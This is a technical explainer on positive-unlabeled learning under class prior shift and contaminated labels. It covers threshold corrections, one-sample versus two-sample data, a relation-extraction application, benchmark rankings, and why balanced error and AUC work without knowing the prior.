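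Class prior shift is equivalent to a change in the costs of errors. Suppose a false alarm costs α and a miss costs 1 − α. If an item's posterior is q, flagging it costs α(1 − q) on average and leaving it costs (1 − α)q, so flagging is cheaper when q is above α. A threshold of 0.845 is therefore also the right one for the original population when a false alarm costs 0.845 and a miss costs 0.155. Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama prove that the two problems always have the same best classifier when

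α/(1 − α) = [π/(1 − π)] / [π′/(1 − π′)]

The odds of a positive are 7/3 in training and 3/7 in use, a ratio of (7/3)/(3/7) ≈ 5.4. The classifier should therefore treat a false alarm as 5.4 times as bad as a miss.

The same calculation can account for one kind of error being more harmful than the other. Suppose a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, as it might be in cancer screening. The odds threshold falls from 5.4 to 5.4/9 ≈ 0.6, and the posterior threshold from 0.845 to about 0.38. This is below the usual ½ because the difference in harm outweighs the shift.

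### What the correct prior was worth on six datasets

Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama tested both kinds of correction on six datasets, with 500 positives and 2,000 unlabeled items for training and 500 items for testing. In one set of experiments, π was 0.7 and π′ was 0.3. They gave every method the correct π but varied the value they gave for π′. Setting it to 0.7 meant ignoring the shift.

The table shows average accuracy over 10 trials for two of the six methods. The linear method minimizes the deployment risk R′ with a piecewise-linear loss, so it needs retraining for each assumed π′. The density-ratio method estimates r(x) = p+(x)/p(x) once, and only its threshold depends on π′.

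| Dataset | Linear, π′ assumed 0.7 | Linear, 0.5 | Linear, 0.3 (correct) | Density ratio, π′ assumed 0.7 | Density ratio, 0.5 | Density ratio, 0.3 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| banana | 31.8 | 54.9 | 70.2 | 82.1 | 88.7 | 86.4 |
| ijcnn1 | 30.0 | 60.4 | 70.0 | 42.4 | 66.6 | 74.2 |
| MNIST | 71.1 | 72.5 | 74.0 | 72.6 | 84.1 | 81.7 |
| susy | 30.0 | 67.5 | 72.7 | 44.2 | 77.0 | 76.0 |
| cod-rna | 79.6 | 86.2 | 87.3 | 77.8 | 85.4 | 82.8 |
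| magic | 56.2 | 72.6 | 72.7 | 60.3 | 73.6 | 75.8 |

Ignoring the shift often lowered scores severely. On susy, a particle-physics dataset, the linear method scored 30.0%, the same as labeling everything positive when 30% of items are positive. Using the correct prior raised its score to 72.7%. Across all six methods and six datasets, the correct prior beat the training prior in 34 of 36 comparisons. In the larger of the two exceptions, the correct prior lowered the score of a linear model with squared loss on MNIST from 64.0% to 52.3%.

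Accuracy overstates some of these gains. Labeling everything negative would score 70%, so the linear method's 72.7% on susy is only 2.7 points better than that. On the same data, a kernel-based version of the method went from exactly 30.0% to exactly 70.0%, with no variation between trials at either score. It had almost certainly switched from labeling everything positive to labeling everything negative.

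Surprisingly, the density-ratio method did better on four of the six datasets with an incorrect π′ of 0.5 than with the correct 0.3. On the banana dataset, for instance, it scored 88.7% with 0.5 and 86.4% with 0.3. The standard errors were 0.7 and 0.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

A plausible reason is that the corrected threshold is only right for the true density ratio r(x), and the method has to use an estimate. The posterior is π·r(x), so the threshold for r is 0.845/0.7 ≈ 1.21 with the correct prior and 1.0 with an assumed π′ = 0.5. Since the posterior is at most 1, r is at most 1/π ≈ 1.43. The correct threshold is close to that maximum, and an estimate from a few thousand items tends to smooth out the peaks. If many positives with a true ratio of 1.3 get an estimate of 1.1, the correct threshold misses them, while a threshold of 1.0 still catches them.

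The paper's other experiments only partly support this explanation. The average of r over the unlabeled population is always 1, so smoothing should make thresholds closer to 1 work better. When π was 0.5 and the true π′ was 0.3, assuming π′ = 0.4 moved the threshold closer to 1, and accuracy rose on all six datasets, though by only 0.1 points on two of them. When π was 0.4 and the true π′ was 0.8, assuming π′ = 0.6 also moved the threshold closer to 1, but accuracy rose on only one dataset. Deliberately supplying a wrong prior is therefore a poor strategy, and in the main experiment it lowered the density-ratio method's accuracy on ijcnn1 by 7.6 points.

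### When retraining is necessary

Moving the threshold is enough when the scores estimate the posterior well or can be converted into posteriors in a known way. The logistic and squared losses produce such scores, given enough data and a flexible enough model. A density ratio also works once multiplied by π.

Other losses, such as the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), and the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), produce a classifier without estimating the posterior, as Nakajima and Sugiyama (2021) point out in *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class-Prior Shift*. With unlimited data, the sigmoid loss is lowest when every item with a posterior above ½ gets the highest possible score and every item below ½ gets the lowest. An item with a posterior of 0.6 and one with 0.99 then get the same score, so no threshold can separate them, although the best rule for π′ = 0.3 flags only the second.

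Mielniczuk and colleagues call it natural to handle a shift by training a classifier such as nnPU, using it to estimate posteriors, and then moving the threshold. But Kiryo and colleagues used the sigmoid loss in their nnPU experiments, and that loss doesn't yield posteriors. This approach therefore needs a loss that does; the alternative is to retrain with R′. A network trained with the sigmoid loss may still rank items usefully, but the formula can't be used to find its new threshold.

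Retraining requires the original samples and another run for each new value of π′. Nakajima and Sugiyama note that this may be impossible when privacy rules force an organization to delete its training data. But retraining can help a simple model even if its loss is suitable. A straight line can't match the posterior everywhere, and retraining lets it fit best near the new boundary.

Keeping the threshold adjustable can reduce accuracy when the class prior doesn't change. Nakajima and Sugiyama compared nnPU with their density-ratio method on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a known prior and no shift. With between 500 and 4,000 labeled positives, nnPU was generally more accurate. Their theory predicts this, because learning only where the boundary lies is easier than learning the whole density ratio. Confidence that the prior won't change is therefore a reason to train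 the classifier directly.

When the positives or negatives themselves have changed, Kumagai and colleagues combine the training data with a small sample from the deployment population. Their method doesn't require knowing what kind of shift occurred.

### Errors in the assumed prior

Kiryo and colleagues also trained nnPU with priors between 0.8 and 1.2 times the true value. On MNIST, larger errors did more harm, and underestimates were worse than overestimates. On the other three datasets, the best result came from a prior that was 10% or 20% too high. They suggest this is because a higher prior makes the non-negative correction take effect more often, and the resulting drop in overfitting outweighs the harm from the wrong prior.

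Another reason to expect more harm from underestimates is that a low enough assumed prior, π̃, stops the classifier from flagging anything. If the loss counts errors, flagging an item at x contributes p(x) − π̃·p+(x) to the unbiased PU risk, and leaving it unflagged contributes π̃·p+(x). With unlimited data, the best classifier therefore flags x when π̃·r(x) > ½. The wrong prior multiplies every posterior by π̃/π, so if π̃ is less than half of π, π̃·r(x) is below ½ everywhere. In the Gaussian example with π = 0.7 and no shift, a prior 20% too low raises the error rate from 13.9% to 14.6%, and one 20% too high raises it to 14.1%.

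Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, prove a general limit on the damage. They work with several classes, but the argument is short for two. The PU risk is linear in the prior, so using π̃ in place of π changes it by

(π̃ − π) × E+[ℓ(g(x)) − ℓ(−g(x))]

If the loss is always between 0 and 1, this is at most |π̃ − π| in size. In the worst case, the estimated risk is too low by that amount for the chosen classifier and too high by the same amount for the best one. The excess risk, meaning the gap between the two classifiers' true risks, is therefore at most 2|π̃ − π| plus a term for sampling error. *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025) proves a similar bound, also linear in the error in the prior, for a wider family of problems that includes learning from two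 unlabeled samples.

The bound is reassuring about small errors in the prior, but it can be very loose. When the prior is 20% too low in the Gaussian example, the bound allows 28 points of excess error, while the actual excess is 0.7 points.

Nakajima and Sugiyama prove that, for small errors in either prior, the excess risk from a moved threshold also grows at most linearly with the error. In the Gaussian example it grows more slowly at first. If the true π′ is 0.3, assuming 0.4 lowers accuracy by 0.5 points, assuming 0.5 lowers it by 2.0, and assuming 0.7 lowers it by 8.2. Each doubling of the error in π′ roughly quadruples the loss, because accuracy is nearly flat around the best threshold.

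Some quantities are much more sensitive. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) trains classifiers to rank well at low false positive rates, which it estimates from PU data. A wrong prior shifts the estimated false positive rate by

(π − π̃)/(1 − π̃) × (TPR − FPR)

Assuming that π is 0.6 when it is 0.7 makes the classifier with the cut-off of −0.42 appear to flag 44% of negatives, when it flags 28%. Negatives are the minority here, so a modest error in the number of hidden positives is large compared with the number of negatives.

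Errors in estimated priors can be far larger than 0.1. Nakajima and Sugiyama trained nnPU and a retrained, shift-corrected version of it on four image datasets, using estimated priors, and tested both at four values of π′. The correction made almost no difference, with average accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of each other on every dataset, probably because the estimates were poor. On Kuzushiji-MNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, the estimator was off by an average of 0.49 when the true prior was 0.8. Nakajima and Sugiyama attribute some of the high scores to lucky errors in the priors. On CIFAR-10, with a training prior of 0.4 and a deployment prior of 0.2, both methods were 80.3% accurate, while a classifier that labeled everything negative would have been 80% accurate.

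## When labeling some positives changes the share left in the unlabeled data

Class prior shift can also occur inside a training set. The PU risk estimator assumes that the unlabeled data have the same class prior π as the population. Whether they do depends on how researchers collected the data.

In Bekker and Davis's example of the two-sample setting, a classifier predicts people's socioeconomic status from health records. The positives come from health centers in upper-class neighborhoods, and the unlabeled records come from a random selection of centers. The class prior of the unlabeled records stays π no matter how many positives the researchers gather separately.

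*Single-sample Versus Case-control Sampling Scheme for Positive Unlabeled Data* (Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk, 2023) illustrates the one-sample setting with a poll that asks randomly chosen people whether they text while driving. People who say no are unlabeled, because some of them may be lying. People who say yes are the labeled positives, and labeling them leaves fewer positives in the unlabeled group.

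Let π_labeled be the share of the whole sample that has a label. All of those items are positive, so the positives left over make up π − π_labeled of the sample, and the unlabeled items make up 1 − π_labeled. The class prior of the unlabeled data is therefore

π_u = (π − π_labeled) / (1 − π_labeled)

Suppose 300 of 1,000 people text while driving and a third of them admit it. That leaves 900 unlabeled people, of whom 200 text while driving, or 22.2% instead of 30%. Labeling a third of the positives cuts the odds of a positive among the remaining people by a third, from 3:7 to 2:7. If the labeled positives are a random draw from p+, so are the unlabeled ones, and only the class prior has shifted.

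### Subtracting too many hidden positives

The detector from earlier flags 90% of positives and 5% of negatives. Among the 900 unlabeled people, it flags 180 positives and 35 negatives, or 23.9%. A method written for two samples estimates the false alarms by subtracting π·TPR, which is 0.3 × 0.9 = 27%, from this share. The result is −3.1% of the population, but the true figure is 3.5%.

There are two equivalent ways to fix this. One is to use the risk for a shifted deployment population from the previous section, with π_u as the training prior and π as the deployment prior:

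R(g) = π·E+[ℓ(g(x))] + (1 − π)/(1 − π_u) × (Eu[ℓ(−g(x))] − π_u·E+[ℓ(−g(x))])

The fraction equals 1 − π_labeled, or 0.9 here, so 0.9 × (0.239 − 0.222 × 0.9) gives the correct 3.5%. The other fix is to put the labeled positives back into the unlabeled sample before averaging over it. The detector then flags 305 of 1,000 people, and 0.305 − 0.27 is again 3.5%. Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk point out that this fix changes one line of code. Both fixes still require a value for π.

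In theory the uncorrected risk does little harm. If the loss counts errors, the estimate is too low by (π − π_u)·(TPR − FPR). Since TPR − FPR equals 1 − 2·BER, minimizing the estimate is the same as minimizing the ordinary error rate plus 2(π − π_u)·BER. In the two-Gaussian example with π = 0.3 and a third of the positives labeled, the cut-off moves from 0.42 to 0.36, and the error rate stays at 13.9%. Even labeling 90% of the positives would raise the error rate only to 14.1%. When π = ½ the cut-off doesn't move, because BER and the error rate are then the same.

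### More labels, worse classifiers

A neural network trained this way can do much worse. Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk drew 1,000 items from each of 18 datasets, labeled between 10% and 90% of the positives at random, and trained two versions of nnPU, the method with the non-negative correction. The first was the original, written for two samples, and the second averaged over all the data instead of only the unlabeled part. The table shows test accuracy, averaged over 10 runs, on the MNIST digits (51% positive) and on a set of text messages (13% spam).

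| Positives labeled | MNIST: π_u | MNIST: original | MNIST: corrected | Spam: original | Spam: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 95.2 | 93.7 | 88.7 | 89.4 |
| 30% | 42% | 95.2 | 96.8 | 96.6 | 95.6 |
| 50% | 34% | 92.4 | 98.2 | 97.9 | 97.2 |
| 70% | 24% | 85.4 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 98.2 |
| 90% | 9% | 67.8 | 99.2 | 98.7 | 98.3 |

On MNIST, the original method got worse as it received more labels. The non-negative correction is the more likely cause, since a misplaced optimum can't explain the decline when π is almost exactly ½. The correction partly undoes training when the estimated loss on negatives falls below zero. With the wrong prior, that estimate is negative for any classifier whose false positive rate is below π_labeled × TPR. With 90% of the positives labeled, π_labeled is 0.46, so the correction can start while the network still classifies nearly half of the negatives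 as positive.

Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk saw this when they tracked the risk during training on photographs of snacks. The estimated loss on negatives soon fell to about zero, although the properly calculated loss was still positive. This triggered the correction, and the updates that followed undid useful learning.

With 90% of positives labeled, the corrected version was more accurate on 16 of the 18 datasets, though by less than one point on some. Spam was one of the two exceptions. With only 10% labeled, the original was better on 11 of the 18, although Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk write that the corrected version's advantage begins at that level. When 10% are labeled, a balanced dataset has about 50 labeled positives, so overfitting is a serious danger, and a correction that takes effect too often may help. Kiryo and colleagues gave the same explanation when overestimated priors improved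 their results.

The opposite mistake, using the one-sample version on two-sample data, can be even more damaging. On satellite images with 30% positives, the one-sample version was 24.6% accurate at the highest proportion of labels, compared with 95.6% for the correct version. Labeling everything negative would have been about 70% accurate.

Such mix-ups occur in published comparisons. *Advances in Positive Unlabeled Data Modeling* (Wawrzeńczyk, 2025) describes a 2020 paper that states one-sample assumptions but compares its new method with five others, four of which were designed for two samples. A 2025 paper makes the reverse error.

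### Relations that annotators missed

One-sample data arise naturally in document-level relation extraction, which aims to find every relation stated in a document, such as which person was born in which town. A document that mentions 20 people, places and dates in total has 380 ordered pairs, and each pair could have any of dozens of relations. Annotators can't check them all, so they mark some true relations and miss others.

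Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Positive-Unlabeled Learning Framework for Document-Level Relation Extraction*, treated the unmarked relations as unlabeled instead of negative. They used two datasets:

| Dataset | Training documents | Source of training labels | Relation types | Relations per training document | Relations per test document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocRED (Wikipedia) | 3,053 | annotators revising suggested relations | 96 | 12.5 | 34.9 |
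| ChemDisGene (biomedical abstracts) | 76,942 | automatic matching with a database | 14 | 2.1 | 7.2 |

The test documents have far more labeled relations because annotators labeled them more thoroughly. Judging by these averages, only about a third of the true relations in the training documents have labels.

Their method treats each relation type as a separate PU problem and uses the first of the two fixes, which puts π_u in the risk. They adapted it from Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama's work on shift between training and deployment. They assumed that each relation was three times as common as its labels. If 0.3% of pairs have a relation and a third of those are labeled, then about 0.2% of the unlabeled pairs have it. An uncorrected method would subtract as if 0.3% had it, which is 50% too high.

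Wang, Liu and colleagues also introduced a new loss, which compares each relation's score with a score for "no relation". The table therefore includes a version with the new loss that treats unlabeled pairs as negatives. The first row is ATLOP, an existing model that also treats unlabeled pairs as negatives. The DocRED results use the smaller of the two language models the researchers tried.

| Training method | DocRED: precision | DocRED: recall | DocRED: F1 | ChemDisGene: precision | ChemDisGene: recall | ChemDisGene: F1 |
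|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLOP | 92.5 | 28.2 | 43.3 | 76.2 | 29.7 | 42.7 |
| New loss, unlabeled as negative | 83.8 | 38.9 | 53.1 | 69.8 | 34.9 | 46.6 |
| New loss, PU without correction | 63.4 | 48.7 | 55.1 | 46.9 | 44.9 | 45.9 |
| New loss, PU with correction | 70.4 | 46.7 | 56.1 | 54.3 | 43.9 | 48.6 |

The full method beat ATLOP by about 13 points of F1 on DocRED, but only about one of those points came from correcting for the shifted prior. Most of the gain already appears in the second row, which uses no PU learning. The correction helped more on ChemDisGene, where PU learning without the correction did worse than treating unlabeled pairs as negatives.

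On both datasets the correction raised precision by about seven points and lowered recall by one or two. This is expected because the uncorrected risk puts extra weight on BER, which lowers the threshold for flagging when positives are rare. F1 rose more for the most common relations, by 2.5 points for the top ten on DocRED and 3.3 for the top five on ChemDisGene. Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute this to annotators being more likely to label common relations, which shifts those relations' priors further.

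They also tested two extremes. In the first, they used a thoroughly relabeled version of the DocRED training set and set π equal to π_labeled, which makes π_u zero and turns their method into ordinary supervised learning. Its F1 was 74.3, compared with 73.5 for ATLOP. In the second, they kept at most one label per relation type in each document, an average of 5.4 labels. ATLOP's F1 fell to 17.0, with a recall of 9.4%, while their method scored 47.2. Neither test included the uncorrected PU method, so the results don't show how much the correction adds. The correction should matter little with so few labels, because almost all the positives are still in the unlabeled data.

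The assumed prior matters about as much as the correction. Assuming that relations were four times as common as their labels, rather than three times, lowered F1 on DocRED by 1.6 points, and assuming they were twice as common lowered it by 0.9. Three is close to the actual ratios of test to training relations, 2.8 and 3.4, but someone without thoroughly labeled documents wouldn't know that.

The labeled relations are not a random sample of all true relations either. Wang, Liu and colleagues consider this bias one of the method's main bottlenecks, especially when labels are scarce. Returning the labeled positives to the unlabeled data would restore a fair sample of the population, whichever positives the annotators chose, but averages over the labeled positives would still be biased.

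### The 2025 benchmark and its rankings

In their 2025 benchmark, Wang, Wu and colleagues call the problem "internal label shift" and present it as a new discovery in PU learning, although the 2022 and 2023 studies had already described and corrected it. Their new contribution is to measure how much the problem distorts comparisons between algorithms.

The study tests 17 algorithms on two image datasets and two datasets of written characters, dividing each dataset's classes into positive and negative in two ways. About half the items are positive. The main experiments use one-sample data with 30% of the positives labeled, which leaves about 41% positives in the unlabeled data. The researchers ran each algorithm on three random splits of the data, with 10 random settings per split, and chose among the trained models without using labeled negatives.

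Six of the algorithms were designed for two samples. Wang, Wu and colleagues ran each as published and again with a correction that adds the labeled positives to every batch of unlabeled data. The table gives accuracy on one CIFAR-10 task and one task from Letter, a character-recognition dataset. The ranks are among all 17 algorithms, first with none of the six corrected and then with all six.

| Algorithm | CIFAR-10: as published | CIFAR-10: corrected | Letter: as published | Letter: corrected |
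|---|---|---|---|---|
| uPU (unbiased risk) | 80.2 (13th) | 85.9 (6th) | 75.0 (15th) | 92.2 (1st) |
| nnPU | 82.0 (9th) | 85.5 (9th) | 85.1 (8th) | 91.9 (2nd) |
| nnPU-GA (a variant of nnPU) | 84.3 (7th) | 85.8 (7th) | 85.1 (9th) | 91.0 (5th) |
| PUSB | 81.5 (11th) | 86.2 (5th) | 85.7 (6th) | 91.4 (4th) |
| VPU | 84.9 (5th) | 86.4 (3rd) | 89.9 (2nd) | 91.8 (3rd) |
| Dist-PU | 81.6 (10th) | 87.1 (1st) | 77.1 (14th) | 67.7 (15th) |

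On Letter, the unbiased risk estimator from 2015 rose from near the bottom to first place, and corrected algorithms took the top five places. The order at the top of the CIFAR-10 ranking is less certain, because gaps of half a point are about as large as the variation between splits.

The correction lowered Dist-PU's accuracy on both Letter tasks, on the second CIFAR-10 task and on one of the two tasks from ImageNette, the other image dataset. These results contradict the claim by Wang, Wu and colleagues that the correction consistently improves two-sample methods such as Dist-PU.

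Some of the correction's benefit for nnPU appears to come from a better threshold. On all four image tasks, the correction raised nnPU's accuracy by 0.9 to 4.6 points but lowered its AUC by 0.4 to 2.7 points on a scale of 100. On the CIFAR-10 task in the table, precision rose from 77.2% to 83.7% and recall fell from 91.0% to 88.2%, the same pattern as in relation extraction. On Letter, both accuracy and AUC rose, so there the correction also improved the ranking of items.

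When Wang, Wu and colleagues labeled more positives in the image datasets, the uncorrected two-sample methods again got worse. A new one-sample algorithm can therefore appear to beat older two-sample ones just because its developers tested them all on one-sample data, and its apparent lead will tend to grow with the share of positives they label.

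## Training on contaminated labels without knowing the contamination: why balanced error and AUC work

Unlike the corrections described so far, training for a low balanced error rate (BER) or a high AUC does not require a value for the class prior π. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved this in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* for a broad family of unreliable labels that includes positive and unlabeled (PU) data.

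The analysis uses the unlabeled-unlabeled model from the first section, with one sample labeled positive and the other negative. A share θ of the items labeled positive are actually positive, and so are a smaller share θ′ of the items labeled negative. PU data fit this model if we label every unlabeled item negative. Then θ = 1, and θ′ is π for two-sample data and π_u for one-sample data.

Random labeling mistakes also fit the model. Suppose 10% of items are positive, and annotators mislabel 20% of the positives and 40% of the negatives. They then label 44% of all items positive (8% correctly and 36% wrongly), so θ = 8/44 ≈ 0.18. They label the other 56% negative (54% correctly and 2% wrongly), so θ′ = 2/56 ≈ 0.04.

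### Why the best classifier stays the same

A classifier flags θ·TPR + (1 − θ)·FPR of the items labeled positive and θ′·TPR + (1 − θ′)·FPR of the items labeled negative. Someone who trusts the labels would take these two shares for the true and false positive rates. The difference between them is

(θ − θ′)·(TPR − FPR)

BER equals ½·(1 − (TPR − FPR)), so the BER measured with contaminated labels is

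contaminated BER = (θ − θ′)·BER + (1 − θ + θ′)/2

Contamination shrinks the gap between every classifier's BER and ½ by the same factor, so it can't change which of two classifiers has the lower BER. The best classifier for the contaminated population is therefore also the best for the clean one. Blum and Mitchell proved this for randomly flipped labels in 1998, and Lee and Liu for PU data in 2003.

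The same identity holds for AUC:

contaminated AUC = (θ − θ′)·AUC + (1 − θ + θ′)/2

In *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove the formula by drawing one item from each sample. Both labels are right with probability θ(1 − θ′), and the classifier's ranking then matches the labels with probability AUC. Both labels are wrong with probability (1 − θ)θ′, and the ranking then matches them with probability 1 − AUC. In the remaining cases, the two items belong to the same class, so the ranking matches the labels half the time. Adding up the cases, weighted by their probabilities, gives the formula.

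In the two-Gaussian example with PU data and π = 0.3, θ − θ′ is 0.7. The best cut-off for BER is 0, where the true BER is 0.159. Measured on the PU data, this BER becomes 0.7 × 0.159 + 0.15 = 0.261, and the true AUC of 0.921 becomes 0.795. Recovering the true values requires knowing θ − θ′, but finding the best cut-off does not.

The AUC identity also helps in choosing among trained models when there are no labeled negatives. In their 2025 benchmark, Wang and colleagues calculate a "proxy AUC", the probability that a labeled positive outscores an unlabeled item. They prove that a model with a higher expected proxy AUC also has a higher true AUC, for both one-sample and two-sample data. Their corresponding proxy for accuracy requires a value for π.

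### Treating unlabeled items as negatives

Menon and colleagues derive a simple method from the BER identity. The first step is to train a model to estimate the probability that an item has a positive label, treating all unlabeled items as negatives. The second is to flag the items whose estimated probability exceeds the observed base rate (the share of training items that have a positive label).

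The estimated probability exceeds the base rate exactly when items like x are more common in the sample labeled positive than in the sample labeled negative. The difference between the two samples' distributions at x is (θ − θ′)·(p+(x) − p−(x)), which is positive exactly when p+(x) > p−(x). Flagging those items minimizes BER.

The usual threshold of one half can miss every positive. Suppose the training set in the Gaussian example contains 1,000 labeled positives and 4,000 unlabeled items, of which 30% are positive, so the base rate of labels is 0.2. The probability that an item at x has a label is 0.2 at x = 0 and rises with x, but stays below 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.45. A threshold of one half would therefore flag nothing, while a threshold of 0.2 puts the cut-off at x = 0 and gives the lowest possible BER.

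Maximizing accuracy with the same model requires knowing π. The best threshold is 0.29 if 30% of the unlabeled items are positive, but 0.56 if only 10% are. The BER threshold is 0.2 in both cases. The recipe also works for one-sample data without correction, because it uses neither π nor π_u.

The target also doesn't depend on π′, the share of positives in deployment, so class prior shift leaves it unchanged. But Lu and colleagues' objection to minimizing BER applies here. With 5% positives, the cut-off at 0 misclassifies 15.9% of items, while flagging nothing would misclassify 5%.

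### Other measures and more than two classes

Menon and colleagues also asked which other measures have this advantage. They considered measures whose single best classifier flags every item with a posterior above some threshold, which is ½ for accuracy and π for BER. On contaminated data, the corresponding threshold usually depends on θ, θ′ and π. They proved that it can be determined from the observed base rate alone, for every population and every level of contamination, only if the threshold on clean data is π.

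They conclude that BER is the only such measure. Strictly speaking, the proof singles out BER's best classifier, which other measures, such as the square of BER, can share.

A second result concerns weighted sums of the two error rates. Suppose a miss rate m has weight w and a false positive rate f has weight v. On PU data, where the labeled positives are clean, the apparent false positive rate is θ′(1 − m) + (1 − θ′)f. The weighted sum measured on those data is therefore

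(w − vθ′)·m + v(1 − θ′)·f + vθ′

The two error rates keep their relative weights only if w = v, in which case the weighted sum is a constant multiple of BER. With any other weights, minimizing the measured sum is the wrong goal.

Both results assume that π, θ and θ′ can take any values independently of one another. If something ties them together, other measures can work too:

- **Equal flip rates.** If annotators mislabel 30% of each class, an item with a posterior of ½ gets a positive label with probability ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.3 = ½. The best threshold for accuracy is still ½, and nobody needs to know the flip rate. If they mislabel 20% of positives and 40% of negatives, the threshold moves to ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.6.
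- **Two-sample PU data.** Here θ′ equals π, so any posterior threshold that is a fixed multiple of π also works. Flagging items with a posterior above 2π, for instance, means flagging those with a density ratio p+(x)/p(x) above 2.
- **One-sample PU data.** Lee and Liu proposed maximizing the square of recall divided by the share of all items flagged. This equals precision times recall, divided by π. The labeled positives provide an estimate of recall, and the share flagged requires no labels, so one can maximize the product of precision and recall without knowing π.

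The BER identity also requires exactly two classes. Suppose annotators confuse cats with dogs but label cars correctly. If one classifier misclassifies 10% of cats as dogs and another misclassifies 10% of cats as cars, they have the same true balanced error. But the first has the lower balanced error on the contaminated data, because some cats are labeled "dog" and its mistakes sometimes match those wrong labels.

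Methods for many classes therefore offer weaker guarantees. Akhtar, Akarsh J. and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Adjustment with Reliability-Guided Embedding for Imbalanced Learning with Noisy Labels*, limit the influence of any label that conflicts with a confident model prediction. They state that this isn't guaranteed to recover the clean posterior under arbitrary corruption. They trained on three image datasets with unequal class sizes, after replacing 20% or 40% of the labels with random wrong ones. Their method averaged a balanced error of 70.0%, compared with 72.3% for the strongest competing method.

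### Tests with deliberately flipped labels

Menon and colleagues tested the two-class theory on 13 datasets. They randomly flipped training labels, trained and tuned a small neural network on the corrupted labels, and measured its performance on test data with correct labels. They averaged the results for each setting over 100 random corruptions.

The table shows six of the datasets, with 20% of positives and 40% of negatives mislabeled. The values of θ − θ′ follow from these flip rates and each dataset's share of positives.

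| Dataset | Items | Positives | θ − θ′ | BER: correct labels | BER: flipped labels | AUC: correct labels | AUC: flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (3 against 8) | 13,966 | 48.9% | 0.41 | 3.6% | 4.1% | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| spambase | 4,601 | 39.4% | 0.39 | 6.9% | 10.5% | 0.975 | 0.951 |
| splice | 3,190 | 24.0% | 0.29 | 3.4% | 13.3% | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| segment | 2,310 | 14.3% | 0.20 | 0.0% | 3.2% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
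| housing | 506 | 6.9% | 0.11 | 10.9% | 47.9% | 0.855 | 0.559 |
| car | 1,728 | 3.8% | 0.06 | 0.6% | 37.5% | 0.996 | 0.795 |

On MNIST, the network did almost as well with a third of its labels wrong as with clean labels, but on the housing data it did little better than guessing. The flip rates are the same in every row, but when positives are rare, most items labeled positive are mislabeled negatives. In the housing data, only about 13% of the items labeled positive are real positives.

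This makes learning harder because, by the identity, a classifier whose true BER is 10 points above the best possible has a contaminated BER only 10 × (θ − θ′) points above the best. That is 4.1 points on MNIST but 0.6 points on car, where sampling error can easily hide it. Detecting a given difference in true BER takes roughly 1/(θ − θ′)² times as much data as with clean labels, or about 6 times as much on MNIST and 280 times as much on car. Menon and colleagues' bound on the excess BER also contains the factor 1/(θ − θ′). They suggest that the smaller datasets had too few items for the amount of noise, and report that results on their largest dataset, with 191,779 items, held up even at high flip rates.

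For two-sample PU data the factor is 1/(1 − π), so rare positives help. If 1% of the unlabeled items are positive, the factor is about 1.01, and treating them all as negatives does almost no harm. If 70% are positive, it rises to 3.3.

On the segment dataset, the rise in BER must instead come from the threshold, because the network still ranked the test items almost perfectly. The two classes are easy to separate, so with these flip rates a true positive has a positive label with probability 0.8, and a true negative has one with probability 0.4. The threshold is the observed base rate, 0.457, which is close enough to 0.4 that small errors in the estimated probabilities can push negatives over it.

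Menon and colleagues also classified the same items with a threshold chosen for accuracy, using estimated flip rates. With the true flip rates, that threshold would be 0.6, halfway between the two groups. The overall error rate was 0.31%, which implies a BER of at most about 1.1%, compared with 3.2% in the table. The observed base rate is the right threshold when the probabilities are exact, but it can be unreliable when positives are rare.

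A high BER after training on bad labels can mean either that training went wrong or that the classes overlap. To tell which, *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) estimates the best achievable BER and AUC from distorted soft labels, which are probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. A soft label can be the average of several annotators' votes, and the error from averaging m votes shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

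### From counted errors to smooth losses

The BER identity applies to counted errors, but training minimizes a smooth surrogate loss. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, worked out what happens when a loss ℓ takes the place of the error count. Giving both samples equal weight, the contaminated risk is

½·(θ·E+[ℓ(g)] + (1 − θ)·E−[ℓ(g)] + θ′·E+[ℓ(−g)] + (1 − θ′)·E−[ℓ(−g)])

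Here g is the score of an item, and E+ and E− are averages over positives and negatives. The second and third terms come from the mislabeled items. Let γ be the sum of the losses for the two possible labels, γ = ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g). Replacing ℓ(g) with γ − ℓ(−g) in the second term, and ℓ(−g) with γ − ℓ(g) in the third, gives

contaminated risk = (θ − θ′) × clean risk + ½·(θ′·E+[γ] + (1 − θ)·E−[γ])

The clean risk is ½·(E+[ℓ(g)] + E−[ℓ(−g)]), the smooth version of BER. The extra term does not measure whether items are classified correctly. For the squared loss, (1 − z)², γ is 2 + 2g², so the extra term penalizes large scores whether or not they are correct. On PU data it penalizes them only for positives.

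This can move the decision boundary. In the Gaussian example, if we fit a straight-line score g(x) = wx + c with the squared loss and flag items with positive scores, the cut-off is halfway between the means of the two samples. With clean labels the means are +1 and −1, so the cut-off is 0. With PU data and π = 0.3, the unlabeled items have a mean of −0.4, which moves the cut-off to 0.3 and raises BER from 15.9% to 16.9%. With π = 0.7, the cut-off is 0.7 and BER is 21.3%.

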